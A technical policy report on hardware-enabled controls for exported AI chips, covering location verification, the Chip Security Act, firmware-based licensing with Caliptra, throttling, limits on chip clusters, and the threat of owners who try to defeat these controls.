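Nvidia already offers a version of this check. In December 2025, it announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported at the time that the software could detect where the chips were, but that customers had to opt in. According to Wccftech, the software identifies the country where a chip is running and has no kill switch.

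The location check times messages between a customer's machines and Nvidia's servers, according to a TechRound report based on a Reuters story. A small program on the customer's computers, called an agent, collects the other data, which Converge Digest says includes readings on power, temperature, networking and the connections between GPUs. The agent can't change the computers' settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so customers can see what it does.

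Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but its attestation feature supports only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A location report on a Hopper chip such as the H100 therefore lacks the service's signed evidence of which GPU it describes. Many of the chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate may be Hopper or older. TechRound reported that Nvidia was considering options for these chips.

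An optional service is unlikely to catch many smugglers, because they have no reason to install it. Nvidia made its service, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some customers on 30 November 2026. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that non-US "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits.

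This gives BIS a baseline, so it can ask why a neocloud's chips have stopped reporting. But the requirement covers only neoclouds, so a smuggler could use a different type of company as a front. Nvidia's servers also do the timing, whereas CSET recommends an independent operator.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make location checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The May 2025 version covered high-performance AI chips in two categories of the US export control list, 3A090 and 4A090. According to CSIS, it would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

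The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" and using techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect.

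The definition of the mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site, so despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company declarations and ping-based signals as options under the draft. The Commerce Department would choose, so the Act could lead to little more than paperwork or to signed timing on every exported GPU.

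Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic" because audits at regular intervals give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The text doesn't require random or short-notice visits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also points out that the deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version. The Commerce Department could fix both weaknesses without a new law, because the deadlines are maximums and the definition doesn't forbid surprise visits.

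In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach the Act and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing criticised the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

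House Republicans then released the defence bill, whose text is dated 8 December. The bill is more than 4,000 pages long and would require companies to track chips closely to prevent smuggling, according to CFi.CN's *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), a Chinese financial news report of 9 December. A vote was possible that week.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". The magazine published his account on 12 November.

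Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster admitted the company "never put anything in writing". Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the conversation, so the account rests on the memory of one supporter of the bill.

Nvidia's products are better evidence. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview appeared, the company ordered its foreign neocloud customers to use software that verifies location, which strongly suggests that the basic technique is feasible. The association's claim that the technique is "untested" is stronger. No public trial has shown how often signed timing would miss a determined smuggler or raise a false alarm about an honest owner, and CSET's proposed testing period would help measure both.

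Privacy is also in dispute. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, argues that ping-based checks would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would reveal nothing about the models or data on it. That is true of the timing exchange, which needs only a random number and a signature. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, so a mandate's effect on privacy would depend on whether regulators required only the timing exchange or the whole monitoring service.

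Export controls also cover more than location. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and for what purpose. A GPU in an approved Malaysian data centre can pass every timing test while a company in China rents it over the internet. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule on this kind of remote access, and the defence bill would have the department license such access. To enforce such a rule, officials need to know who a cloud company's customers are, and a signed reply from the chip doesn't identify them.

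## Licences and limits that stop or slow a chip

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. Offline licensing would let a regulator eventually stop the chip by issuing no more licences for it.

The RAND and CNAS proposals describe such licences only in outline. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out in more detail a minimal version that a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update.

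### The licence and the loop

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file with four parts:

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Device ID | Ties the licence to one chip |
| Licence number | Must be higher than any number the chip has already used |
| Allowance | The number of clock cycles the chip may run, 10¹⁵ in Petrie's example |
| Regulator's signature | Prevents the owner from forging or editing the licence |

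Clock cycles are a crude measure of computing, but the aim here is only to switch a chip on or off. The chip follows this loop:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its storage for a licence.
2. It checks that the device ID is its own, the licence number is higher than the last one used, the allowance makes sense (it isn't negative, for example), and the signature matches the regulator's public key.
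3. If no licence passes, the chip refuses to compute and asks for a new one.
4. If one passes, the chip permanently records the licence number, then adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
6. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

In step 4, the chip must record the number before it adds the allowance. Otherwise, the owner could cut the power between the two actions and use the same licence again.

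Suppose the company in Jakarta sells its accelerator to a smuggler, along with one licence in use and two unused ones. At an assumed clock speed of 1.7 GHz, each licence of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts 6.8 days. If the regulator refuses the next licence request, the chip can run for at most about 20 more days, even if the regulator never finds it.

A larger stockpile of unused licences would delay a chip's shutdown. To prevent hoarding, Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators ask for an attestation report showing that the chip has used its earlier ones.

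The regulator's private key is an obvious target, because anyone who steals it can issue licences. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. Petrie would also keep licensing decisions away from chip manufacturers, who might avoid refusing a customer for fear of bad publicity, though manufacturers could still distribute the licences through their existing servers.

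Joint signatures are also relevant to the main objection to remote disablement, which Ansari considers political rather than technical because many states would not accept a single foreign authority that could switch off their chips. There are proposals to share that authority among several countries, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

### Which steps Caliptra can perform

Caliptra can handle the identity and signature checks. Each chip's fuses hold a unique 128-bit serial number, which Caliptra includes in the certificates it generates. A licence could specify that number, and the regulator could confirm that it belongs to a genuine chip. Caliptra also verifies signatures on request. CHIPS Alliance intended this service for the host chip's firmware, but the same calculation works for a licence.

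| Step in the loop | What Caliptra supplies | What a designer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Match the device ID | A serial number and a key unique to the chip | Code that compares the numbers |
| Check the signature | Signature verification on request | The regulator's public key, stored where the owner can't replace it |
| Reject a used licence | Small fuse counters for firmware versions | A separate counter for licences |
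| Count down the allowance | Nothing | A trustworthy meter on the accelerator |
| Halt at zero | Nothing | A way to stop the data path |

Petrie would put the regulator's public key inside the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it. The licence would then be only as strong as the checks on that firmware. The regulator would want proof that the chip's minimum firmware version excluded every release that predates the licensing scheme. Caliptra's certificates already show the minimum version set in fuses for Caliptra's own firmware. If the licensing code were in the host chip's firmware, the designer would have to arrange a similar report for that firmware.

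The last two rows of the table cover the least developed part of Petrie's design. Petrie warns that an owner might tamper with the meter, use the chip in a way that avoids the usage checks, or disable the halting mechanism. As defences, Petrie suggests comparing several meters, discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree, and tying the usage check to an operation that the chip must perform often. How to halt the chip depends on details of its architecture that manufacturers do not publish.

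A running chip can carry on without Caliptra. If Caliptra suffers a fatal error, it raises a signal on a wire. During start-up, this signal stops the boot from continuing when the host cannot submit a measurement. Once the chip is in normal operation, CHIPS Alliance does not require the host to handle the error immediately, so an accelerator could continue training a model while its root of trust was not working. A licensed chip needs to stop work by default unless something keeps permitting it.

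CNAS (2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip if it lacked valid firmware or an up-to-date licence. Caliptra resembles the part of that module that checks firmware.

### Timers, but no trusted clock

A licence that expired on a set date would be easier to understand than one that lasts 10¹⁵ cycles. But the chip would need a source for the date, and Caliptra's main specification defines no trusted clock.

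Caliptra has a standard timer and a watchdog timer, but neither provides the date when the power comes on. According to CHIPS Alliance, the host chip configures the frequency of the standard timer, which serves Caliptra's processor. If the host declared a frequency ten times too high, Caliptra would count ten real seconds as one. The watchdog timer counts clock cycles and raises an error if Caliptra's firmware stops responding. It can count for more than 1,000 years at 500 MHz, but its purpose is to recover Caliptra from a software fault.

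Caliptra's certificates contain start and end dates, but whoever verifies a certificate has to compare those dates with their own clock. The certificate for the chip's renewable identity (LDevID) always runs from 1 January 2023 to the end of 9999. For the keys tied to firmware, Caliptra copies the dates from the firmware's manifest.

The chip could get the date by sending a random number to a time server, which would sign the number together with the current time. The chip could then count forward with a local timer until the next power cut. This would require a connection after every restart and a timer whose speed the owner couldn't misreport. Without those, a licence can expire after a set amount of work but not on a set date.

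### How many licences fit in a chip

To reject a used licence, the chip has to remember the highest licence number it has accepted, even after losing power. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for this record because an owner can often write to it from outside the chip. If the chip signed the record, that would prevent edits but not replays, because the owner could copy the memory before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards with its valid signature.

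Petrie suggests recording licences in spare fuse bits, the same kind of one-way counter that protects against firmware rollback. Each licence would permanently burn one bit. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 says the chip has rollback protection, so Petrie infers that it has suitable memory. It is unknown how much of that memory is free, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits.

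Caliptra offers a useful yardstick, since its specification requires each rollback counter to reach at least 64. With one step per licence, and a chip that runs continuously at 1.7 GHz:

> one licence = 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days
>
> 64 licences × 6.8 days ≈ 436 days, or about 14 months
>
> five-year life ÷ 64 licences ≈ 28.5 days per licence

The chip would run out of counter steps after 14 months, long before the end of its useful life. For the counter to last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 28 days, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles. CHIPS Alliance's draft for version 2.1 sets aside 128 fuse bits for each of two counters, one for Caliptra's firmware and one for the manifest. A counter with 128 steps would cut the minimum licence length to about 14 days.

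A designer would need to provide fuses for licences separate from those for the firmware counter. Caliptra rejects firmware whose version number is below the counter, so if licences shared that counter, each new licence would bring the chip closer to rejecting the firmware it was running.

Restarts make the shortage worse. In Petrie's design, any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power, so every restart uses up a licence. A chip that restarted once a week would use up 64 28-day licences in about 15 months. To keep its unused allowance through a restart, the chip would need rewritable memory that its owner could not alter.

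Longer licences save counter steps, but they delay the effect of a refusal. The earlier example training run of 10²⁵ operations took 29 days on 10,000 chips. If all 10,000 chips had just started 28.5-day licences, the operator could almost finish the run before the regulator's refusal stopped them. With 6.8-day licences, the chips would halt less than a quarter of the way through. Five years of those shorter licences would take about 268 counter steps, plus one for each restart. A new chip could include that many fuses, but an existing one may not have them.

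### Asking permission at every boot

Petrie also describes a version that needs no permanent record of used licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number. The owner sends the request to the regulator, whose server signs it if the chip is on an approved list. The chip checks the signature and the random number, then works for a set number of operations before it has to generate a new request.

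An old approval doesn't work after a restart because the chip generates a new random number. While the power is on, the chip can keep the current number in ordinary working memory. Caliptra suits this version fairly well because it can supply random numbers and verify the reply, but the chip would still need a meter and a way to halt.

The scheme also stops a chip's owner from stockpiling approvals for future restarts, because the regulator can't sign a request that the chip hasn't generated yet.

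For the same reason, the scheme is awkward for air-gapped sites, which have no outside network connection. With ordinary offline licences, the site's operator could email a list of device IDs to the regulator, receive a batch of licences and carry them in on a storage device. The chips could then restart many times without further contact. If every boot requires a fresh approval, someone has to carry requests out and replies back in after each restart.

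If an air-gapped site with 10,000 accelerators lost power overnight, every chip would generate a new request in the morning, and none could work until the replies arrived. Staff could gather the requests into one file and might need only one trip, but the whole site would be idle in the meantime. Each chip that later crashed and restarted on its own would need another exchange. Networked sites would avoid the trips but depend on the regulator's server. If that server failed during a widespread power cut, honest operators could not restart their chips.

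### Could the firmware manifest serve as a licence?

Caliptra's firmware manifest already has several features of a licence. It is a signed file with a version number, and a chip in subsystem mode won't start its control processor without the manifest. CHIPS Alliance doesn't propose it as a licence, so the following test is this report's own analysis.

Suppose every manifest must carry the manufacturer's signature, and the manufacturer signs only with a regulator's approval. The regulator approves a series of manifests with rising version numbers. When the chip starts, the approved control firmware burns a fuse that raises the minimum manifest version above the version just used.

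At the next boot, Caliptra could then refuse:

- a forged manifest, because its signatures would be invalid
- the previous manifest, because its version number would be too low
- firmware that ignored the scheme, because its hash would not be on the list

Each manifest would permit one boot, so with the 128-bit fuse field in the draft specification, a chip could restart roughly 128 times in its life. The control firmware would have to burn the fuse itself, since the owner would have no reason to. If the fuse changed only when the owner installed a newer manifest, the owner could keep the old one and restart with it forever.

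A manifest identifies firmware rather than a chip, and a manufacturer would normally issue the same one for every chip of a given model, so a smuggler could copy the latest manifest from a licensed machine. To prevent this, the regulator could require each manifest to list the hash of a small settings file containing one chip's serial number. The approved firmware would stop if that number didn't match the chip's. Every chip would then need its own manifest, as it would with an ordinary licence.

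The manifest could not expire during a run. Caliptra checks it when firmware loads or changes, and nothing triggers another check after a month or after 10¹⁵ cycles. Caliptra has no clock to measure the time and no meter to measure the chip's work. If Caliptra withdrew approval by clearing the GO bit, the control processor would reset, but the arithmetic circuits might keep running.

An operator could start a 29-day training run under a valid manifest and finish it, even if the regulator withdrew permission on the second day. The manifest would work better against theft, because a thief has to unplug a chip to move it, and the chip would need a new manifest to start again. It would also work against smugglers who bought chips openly, installed them in an approved country and later shipped them elsewhere. It would do little to stop an operator who kept the chips in place and used them for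 a forbidden purpose.

### Slowing a chip to 1%

A chip without a licence need not stop completely. O'Gara and colleagues call anything that limits a chip when it has no valid licence a "throttling action". A designer could throttle the whole chip or only one capability, such as transfers to and from memory.

Kulp and colleagues proposed that an unlicensed GPU fall back to 1% of its performance, according to Ansari. This would probably leave enough capacity for an owner to test the chip and install a new licence, but very little for training. The 29-day run above would take almost eight years at 1% speed. A smuggler would need 100 unlicensed chips to match one licensed chip. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. If the fallback had applied to all of them, they would have provided the computing power of 6,600.

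Kulp and colleagues propose adding logic to GPUs' existing performance counters to set a maximum according to the licence. The chip would slow down when a counter reached that maximum. This approach has the same weaknesses as the counters, which owners can reset or switch off.

A way to slow a chip may be easier to find. GPUs already change their clock speed several times a second, so firmware could perhaps enforce part of the slowdown by capping that speed. But Caliptra doesn't control the accelerator's clock, and the design would fail if the operator's software could raise the speed again. A circuit in the data path that let through only one operation in a hundred would be harder to override, but a manufacturer couldn't add it to chips already sold.

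### Two commercial precedents

Nvidia has already sold chips that slowed down for a particular kind of work. In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying large numbers of its graphics cards, which left fewer for gamers. Nvidia released cards meant to recognise a common type of mining and run it at reduced speed, while games ran normally.

Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limiter from one card, and miners later found ways around it on others. They had a strong financial motive, and because they owned the cards, they could experiment for as long as they liked.

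Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler than the mining limiter because the chip doesn't need to identify the kind of work it is doing. A miner could change a program so that the card no longer detected it as mining, but every program uses clock cycles. That advantage disappears if a regulator wants to limit only AI training, since the chip would then have to distinguish training from other work.

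A mistaken release like Nvidia's could undermine licensing too. Petrie points out that owners could keep using a flawed release indefinitely on any chip whose minimum permitted version hadn't been raised above it. Even if the manufacturer published a corrected version the next day, an owner who preferred the flawed one would not install it.

Intel On Demand, which unlocks functions in certain Intel processors, is a closer precedent for the licence itself. Ansari describes it as commercially viable and similar to the 1% fallback, but buying server processors with locked functions did not become the industry norm.

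Intel's product shows that a manufacturer can make part of a chip depend on a licence and manage those licences for paying customers. It is weaker evidence that such a lock would resist attack. An Intel customer who doesn't buy a licence still has a working processor and would gain only one extra function by breaking the lock, whereas the owner of an accelerator slowed to 1% of its speed would recover nearly the whole value of the chip.

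### Limiting which chips can work together

Kulp and colleagues' "Fixed Set" restricts the connections between chips rather than the computing each chip does. Each chip has fast links only to others in its authorised group, called a pod, and slow links to everything outside it.

Ansari mentions a related proposal, which arose from a BIS request for comment, to keep traffic outside an authorised pod below 1 gigabyte a second. The H100 already has fast links within a pod, but it lacks the restriction on traffic outside it.

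A root of trust helps chips in a pod identify each other when they connect. Before two chips exchange data, each can send the other a random number, check the signature on the reply, and look up the other's identity on a list of the pod's members. Caliptra can supply the identity and sign the reply, so an ordinary chip from outside the pod couldn't pass as a member.

Once two authorised chips have identified each other, their data travels through links that Caliptra doesn't monitor, so an owner could then connect a different device to the cable. O'Gara and colleagues' main solution is to encrypt everything that leaves the chip and give the keys only to authorised partners. Occasional identity checks at random moments would be simpler but probably less secure.

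The link hardware has to do the encryption, because data must be encrypted as fast as the accelerator sends it. The H100 has hardware encryption for PCIe but not for NVLink. Blackwell's NVLink encryption is part of confidential computing, so an owner can presumably choose whether to use it. For a Fixed Set, the link would have to block any traffic not encrypted with an approved key.

Caliptra's key release feature for storage drives suggests one way to connect the root of trust to link encryption. The root of trust could withhold the encryption circuit's key until it has checked the identity of the chip at the other end of the link.

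### Fixed groups and adjustable caps

Permanent pod membership causes trouble when a chip fails, because the replacement would not be on the original list. Operators of large clusters replace broken chips regularly. O'Gara and colleagues consider how to update membership securely an open research question.

They also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip will communicate with. Only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change the cap. The chip checks it periodically and drops connections if the authority has lowered it. The chip would need a monotonic counter so that its owner couldn't restore an old permission with a higher cap.

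A cap on the number of partners each chip can communicate with does not by itself limit the size of the cluster. If each chip may communicate with eight others, the first can pass data to its eight partners, which pass it to theirs, and so on through thousands of chips. A closed pod avoids this because none of its members has a fast connection to the outside. An adjustable cap would require counting every device on the network, and no single component can detect them all. The host processor detects the devices in its own server, and a network switch detects the devices plugged into it. Cluster management software can detect more of the network, but the operator controls that software.

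An operator could also bypass the fast links by sending data from the chip through PCIe to the host processor, which can forward it to another server over an ordinary network. This would slow training, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to the PCIe connection to slow it further. But a chip needs that connection to load its programs and data, so the delay would also affect permitted work.

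The easiest way to defeat networking limits might be to compromise only a few chips and use them as bridges between pods. A few bridges might be enough, as long as the pods don't need to exchange much data. To get around licensing, an owner has to defeat the mechanism on every chip they want to run without permission.

### Training across slow connections

The amount of data the pods need to exchange depends on the training method. In a common arrangement, each pod trains its own copy of the model on different examples. After each step, the pods share their proposed changes to the weights and average them, so the copies stay identical.

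Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, the change to each weight takes up two bytes, and a training step takes ten seconds. Each pod then has to send 200 gigabytes after every step. If the limit of 1 gigabyte a second applies to the pod as a whole, the transfer takes 200 seconds and the chips spend about 95% of their time waiting, so the limit works well against this method.

Low-communication training lets each pod train alone for many steps before sharing its changes. If the pods in this example exchanged changes once every 500 steps, they would compute for 5,000 seconds and then spend 200 seconds on the transfer, so waiting would fall to less than 4% of the total time. The pods' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient, but an operator who can't get permission for a larger cluster may accept that.

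A regulator could respond by setting a lower limit. At 1 megabyte a second, the same exchange would take more than two days. But loading a new 200-gigabyte model into the pod would also take that long, and an operator might need to do that for legitimate reasons. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while permitting other high-performance computing.

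In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues warned that advances in decentralised training could let operators coordinate large runs between pods despite the slow links, and noted that AI developers had a strong interest in training across several distant sites. Ansari reported that by April 2026 startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, which are usually much slower than 1 gigabyte a second. These results don't prove that the method would work for frontier models, which are far larger. But a limit built into a chip has to remain effective for as long as the chip is in use.

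A limit outside the chip would be easier to revise. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a data centre that divides its chips into pods of limited size and uses separate network devices to restrict each pod's outside traffic. Each GPU would be allowed enough traffic to run finished models but too little for frontier training. The company says it aims only to let an outside verifier tell that frontier training either isn't happening at the site or is happening at a much higher cost. The extra cost should make it uneconomical to train a new model at least ten times the size of today's largest.

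Because the restriction is in the network equipment, this design could apply to existing accelerators, and a verifier could lower the allowance as training methods improved. It covers only facilities that an operator has declared and allowed the verifier to equip, so it would not affect smuggled chips in an undeclared building.

Low-communication training is less of a problem for licensing. A run spread across ten sites still uses clock cycles on every chip, and each chip needs its own licence wherever it is. O'Gara and colleagues also expect decentralised training to weaken cluster limits more than licensing or location checks.

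## Security when the chip's owner is the adversary

A licence or a limit has to keep working even when the chip's owner wants to defeat it. The owner may have the chip for years in a building that no inspector visits, and may have a strong financial or military reason to defeat the control.

Engineers developed commercial attestation to protect owners and their customers. A cloud company wants to know that a new accelerator is genuine and that nobody altered its firmware during shipping. A customer who rents the accelerator wants to know that private data will be safe on it. The cloud company usually wants these checks to work, because customers would leave if they caught it tampering with its own servers. Under a governance scheme, the checks may be meant to catch the company itself.

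Existing products reflect the commercial purpose. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Ansari quotes a similar finding from RAND's 2024 report, that the security features in chips like the H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers have also repeatedly broken commercial trusted hardware that its makers had presented as secure.

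### What Caliptra is designed to withstand

CHIPS Alliance assumes an attacker who holds the chip and can connect equipment to any of its pins and ports. The attacker may try to disturb the chip from outside or infer its secrets by measuring it as it runs. Attacks that open the chip's package are out of scope.

| Threat | In Caliptra's scope? | Who has to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software and exposed interfaces | Yes | Caliptra's developers, and the manufacturer for the rest of the chip |
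| Interference or measurement from outside the package | Yes | Both, with some countermeasures only "strongly recommended" |
| Opening the package to reach the circuits | No | The manufacturer |
| Weak physical design of the surrounding silicon | No | The manufacturer |
| Theft of secrets in the factory | No | The manufacturer |

For the most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes that the attacker already controls all the chip's changeable firmware, including Caliptra's own, so Caliptra keeps those secrets in hardware, where firmware can use them but not read them.

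The specification excludes attacks that open the chip's package, but it also requires manufacturers to protect the fuses so that reading the device secret is destructive. This guards against a thief in the supply chain, who has "essentially unlimited time" with the chip before delivery. A thief who could copy the secret without leaving a trace could impersonate the chip years later. If copying ruins the chip, the thief also has to slip a counterfeit into the shipment in its place.

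An owner has even more time than that thief, and some of Caliptra's defences depend on the owner's cooperation. The renewable identity (LDevID) helps only if the owner adds its random bits in a "clean room environment" and registers the new key. A regulator can't trust an adversarial owner to do this, so it has to fall back on the permanent identity (IDevID), which the manufacturer certifies and nobody can renew. If that key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke the certificate, but this won't stop the chip from computing.

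CHIPS Alliance also accepts that someone with physical access "can trivially nullify any recovery or update capabilities". This is a serious problem for a regulator trying to impose an update on an unwilling owner, though it matters little to a cloud company that wants its updates.

Because so much depends on the manufacturer, two chips with identical Caliptra blocks could differ widely in how well they resist attacks by their owners. A regulator would have to test the finished chips.

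### The value of one stolen key

Suppose an attacker copies the private identity key from one accelerator. The damage depends on how others rely on that key.

An attacker with a single stolen key can pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine accelerator and trick a cloud customer into sending private data to it. The attacker can reuse the key against other customers until someone notices and the manufacturer revokes the certificate.

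In a location check, the damage is limited to one chip. With the key from the Jakarta accelerator, a decoy in Jakarta could answer challenges while the real chip worked in China. But each chip has its own key, so hiding 1,000 chips would take 1,000 extractions. If each extraction cost $50,000 and a smuggler made $20,000 on each chip, the check would still deter smuggling, even though a determined attacker could defeat it. (These figures are only illustrative.)

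A stolen identity key doesn't let the owner forge a licence, because the chip checks licences against the regulator's public key. The owner also can't transfer a licence to another chip, because each licence names one device. The owner could, however, sign false reports that the chip had used up its earlier licences or was still in an approved country, and so keep obtaining new ones.

Caliptra aims to make key extraction destructive, which suits governance rather well. If copying a key always ruins the chip, a smuggler can use the copy to fake attestations only for an accelerator that no longer works. A dishonest cloud company could still profit by destroying one accelerator to read its customers' data.

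This protection disappears if many chips share a secret. CHIPS Alliance tells designers to assume that any secret built into every chip of a model has low value, and that its value will fall to zero within a few quarters. An attacker can destroy one chip to obtain the secret, and the loss of one chip won't raise an alarm. A licensing scheme that relied on a common unlock code would have this weakness.

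### Whose authority the chip recognises

An owner may not need to attack the hardware if the chip already accepts their instructions. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* explains that whoever installs the key for checking firmware signatures controls what runs on the device, and therefore its security. In Open Compute Project terms, the manufacturer is the primary signer of a device's firmware, and the owner is the buyer who then takes control of the device.

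Caliptra's firmware must be signed by both the chip's vendor and its owner. The design does not provide for a third signature from a regulator, and several options that serve owners could weaken a governance scheme.

Caliptra has a fuse that turns off protection against old firmware. Depending on the chip, it can be burned in the factory or after delivery. CHIPS Alliance describes the ability to return to an earlier version as critical for the largest cloud companies, which may need to undo a faulty update. A regulated owner could use the same ability to restore firmware from before a licensing scheme began. The setting appears in the certificate for Caliptra's first firmware stage, so a remote verifier can reject any chip with the protection turned off. An offline licence check has no remote verifier, so the chip itself would have to block operation when the protection is off.

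The manufacturer controls who may burn fuses, which CHIPS Alliance intends as protection against sabotage, such as an intruder disabling a chip. A control that stops intruders may still not stop the chip's owner.

Caliptra erases its secrets in debug mode, which protects the keys but doesn't stop the accelerator, because the specification leaves the rest of the chip's debug policy to the manufacturer. An owner who cares only about computing power might give up attestation in return for a chip that no longer checks licences. To prevent this, a designer would have to block normal work on the accelerator while debug access was open.

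### Where to put a regulator's key

A regulator's public key could be stored in firmware that the manufacturer signs. The regulator could instead become a required co-signer of the firmware, or the designer could fix the regulator's key in the silicon.

| Place for the key | Who can change it | What others have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| In manufacturer-signed firmware | The manufacturer, with an update | That the manufacturer will keep the key in every release and block older releases |
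| As a required co-signer | Whoever controls the list of signers | That the regulator will approve urgent fixes and refuse harmful firmware |
| Fixed in silicon | Nobody, once the chip exists | That the regulator will never lose the private key or abuse it, and that the factory built the approved design |

Petrie's 2024 proposal for licensing by firmware update puts the regulator's public key in firmware, which is the easiest choice. If the regulator's private key leaks, the manufacturer can issue an update with a new public key. But the manufacturer could also remove the key, perhaps under pressure from its own government. A foreign regulator would therefore be trusting the manufacturer and every government with power over it.

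If the regulator had to co-sign firmware, the manufacturer could no longer release it alone. Caliptra could support a version of this without new hardware if the fuses held the hash of the regulator's public key instead of the owner's. Both the manufacturer and the regulator would then have to sign each release of Caliptra's firmware. The buyer would lose the veto that the owner's signature was meant to provide, which cloud companies would probably resist. Requiring all three signatures would mean changing Caliptra's boot code, which can be done only in future chips because the code is fixed at manufacture. Alternatively, the manufacturer could keep its signing key in a facility that released a signature only with the regulator's consent. The chip would need no changes, but everyone would have to trust that no other copy of the key existed.

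A co-signer can block a bad update but can't make an owner install a good one. Petrie and Aarne note that voluntary updates are enough for attestation, because the attestation report shows which firmware version is running. Enforcement needs something stronger, so they suggest that each licence state the oldest firmware version it will work with. An owner who refuses an update would then eventually run out of valid licences. With three-month licences, an owner could delay an update for up to three months.

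Co-signing can also harm honest owners by delaying security fixes. If a regulator took two weeks to review the fix for a serious security hole, every chip would stay exposed in the meantime. Petrie and Aarne would spread the authority across several parties and require more signatures for more important changes. A new version of the whole system might need a large majority, while a small adjustment within agreed bounds might need fewer. Even then, it is easy to prove that a party signed an update but much harder to prove that it didn't secretly sign another one, which would probably require evidence from every device holding a copy of its private key.

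A key fixed in silicon gives the strongest protection against a manufacturer that later changes its mind. According to Ansari, Petrie's later design for embedded off-switches hardwires public keys into read-only memory. But if a thief obtained the matching private key, the regulator couldn't replace the public key in chips already sold. Caliptra's handling of the manufacturer's keys suggests a partial remedy. The fuses hold a hash that covers up to four keys of one type, and other fuses can revoke each key individually. A chip with four regulator keys could tolerate the theft of three if someone burned the revocation fuses for those three, but an owner who had bought a stolen key would have a reason not to burn them.

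These arrangements must also hold after resale, when the new owner may never have agreed to the rules. *Ownership Transfer*, from OpenTitan, another open-source root-of-trust project, describes a scheme in which a buyer's keys take effect only if the chip's creator or current owner endorses them. The creator can also attach restrictions to an endorsement, and a later change of owner can't revoke those restrictions. A regulator's conditions could follow a chip from owner to owner in the same way.

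Permanent rules could protect owners as well. Petrie and Aarne consider guaranteeing a minimum performance that no regulator could withdraw, which might reassure a country buying chips from a rival. Setting the minimum too high would weaken the controls, but the guarantee would be worthless if it were too low. If the guaranteed version had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

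### Companies, criminals and states

How much protection a chip needs depends on who owns it. Ansari sorts adversaries into three groups. Commercial companies trying to avoid fees or reporting duties would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, and existing techniques can in principle deal with those. Well-resourced groups in permissive countries could also attack selected chips physically. States have specialised laboratories that can open a chip, study its circuits and alter them.

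A company that cheats also risks being reported by its own staff, so Petrie and Aarne expect it to involve only a few trusted employees. Such a small group would be more likely to plant a software flaw that the company can later call an accident, or to tamper with a few chips that it can report as lost. But dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, so the risk of being reported does not always keep the group small. A state programme might have hundreds of specialists working in secret, with far less risk that one of them would speak out.

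Ansari argues that physical attacks, even by states, are less threatening than they sound, because opening and altering one chip may be feasible but doing so for thousands would be economically implausible. This is convincing when every chip needs its own alteration, but less so when work on one chip reveals a flaw in the design. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might exploit such a flaw across its whole stock, perhaps without opening another chip.

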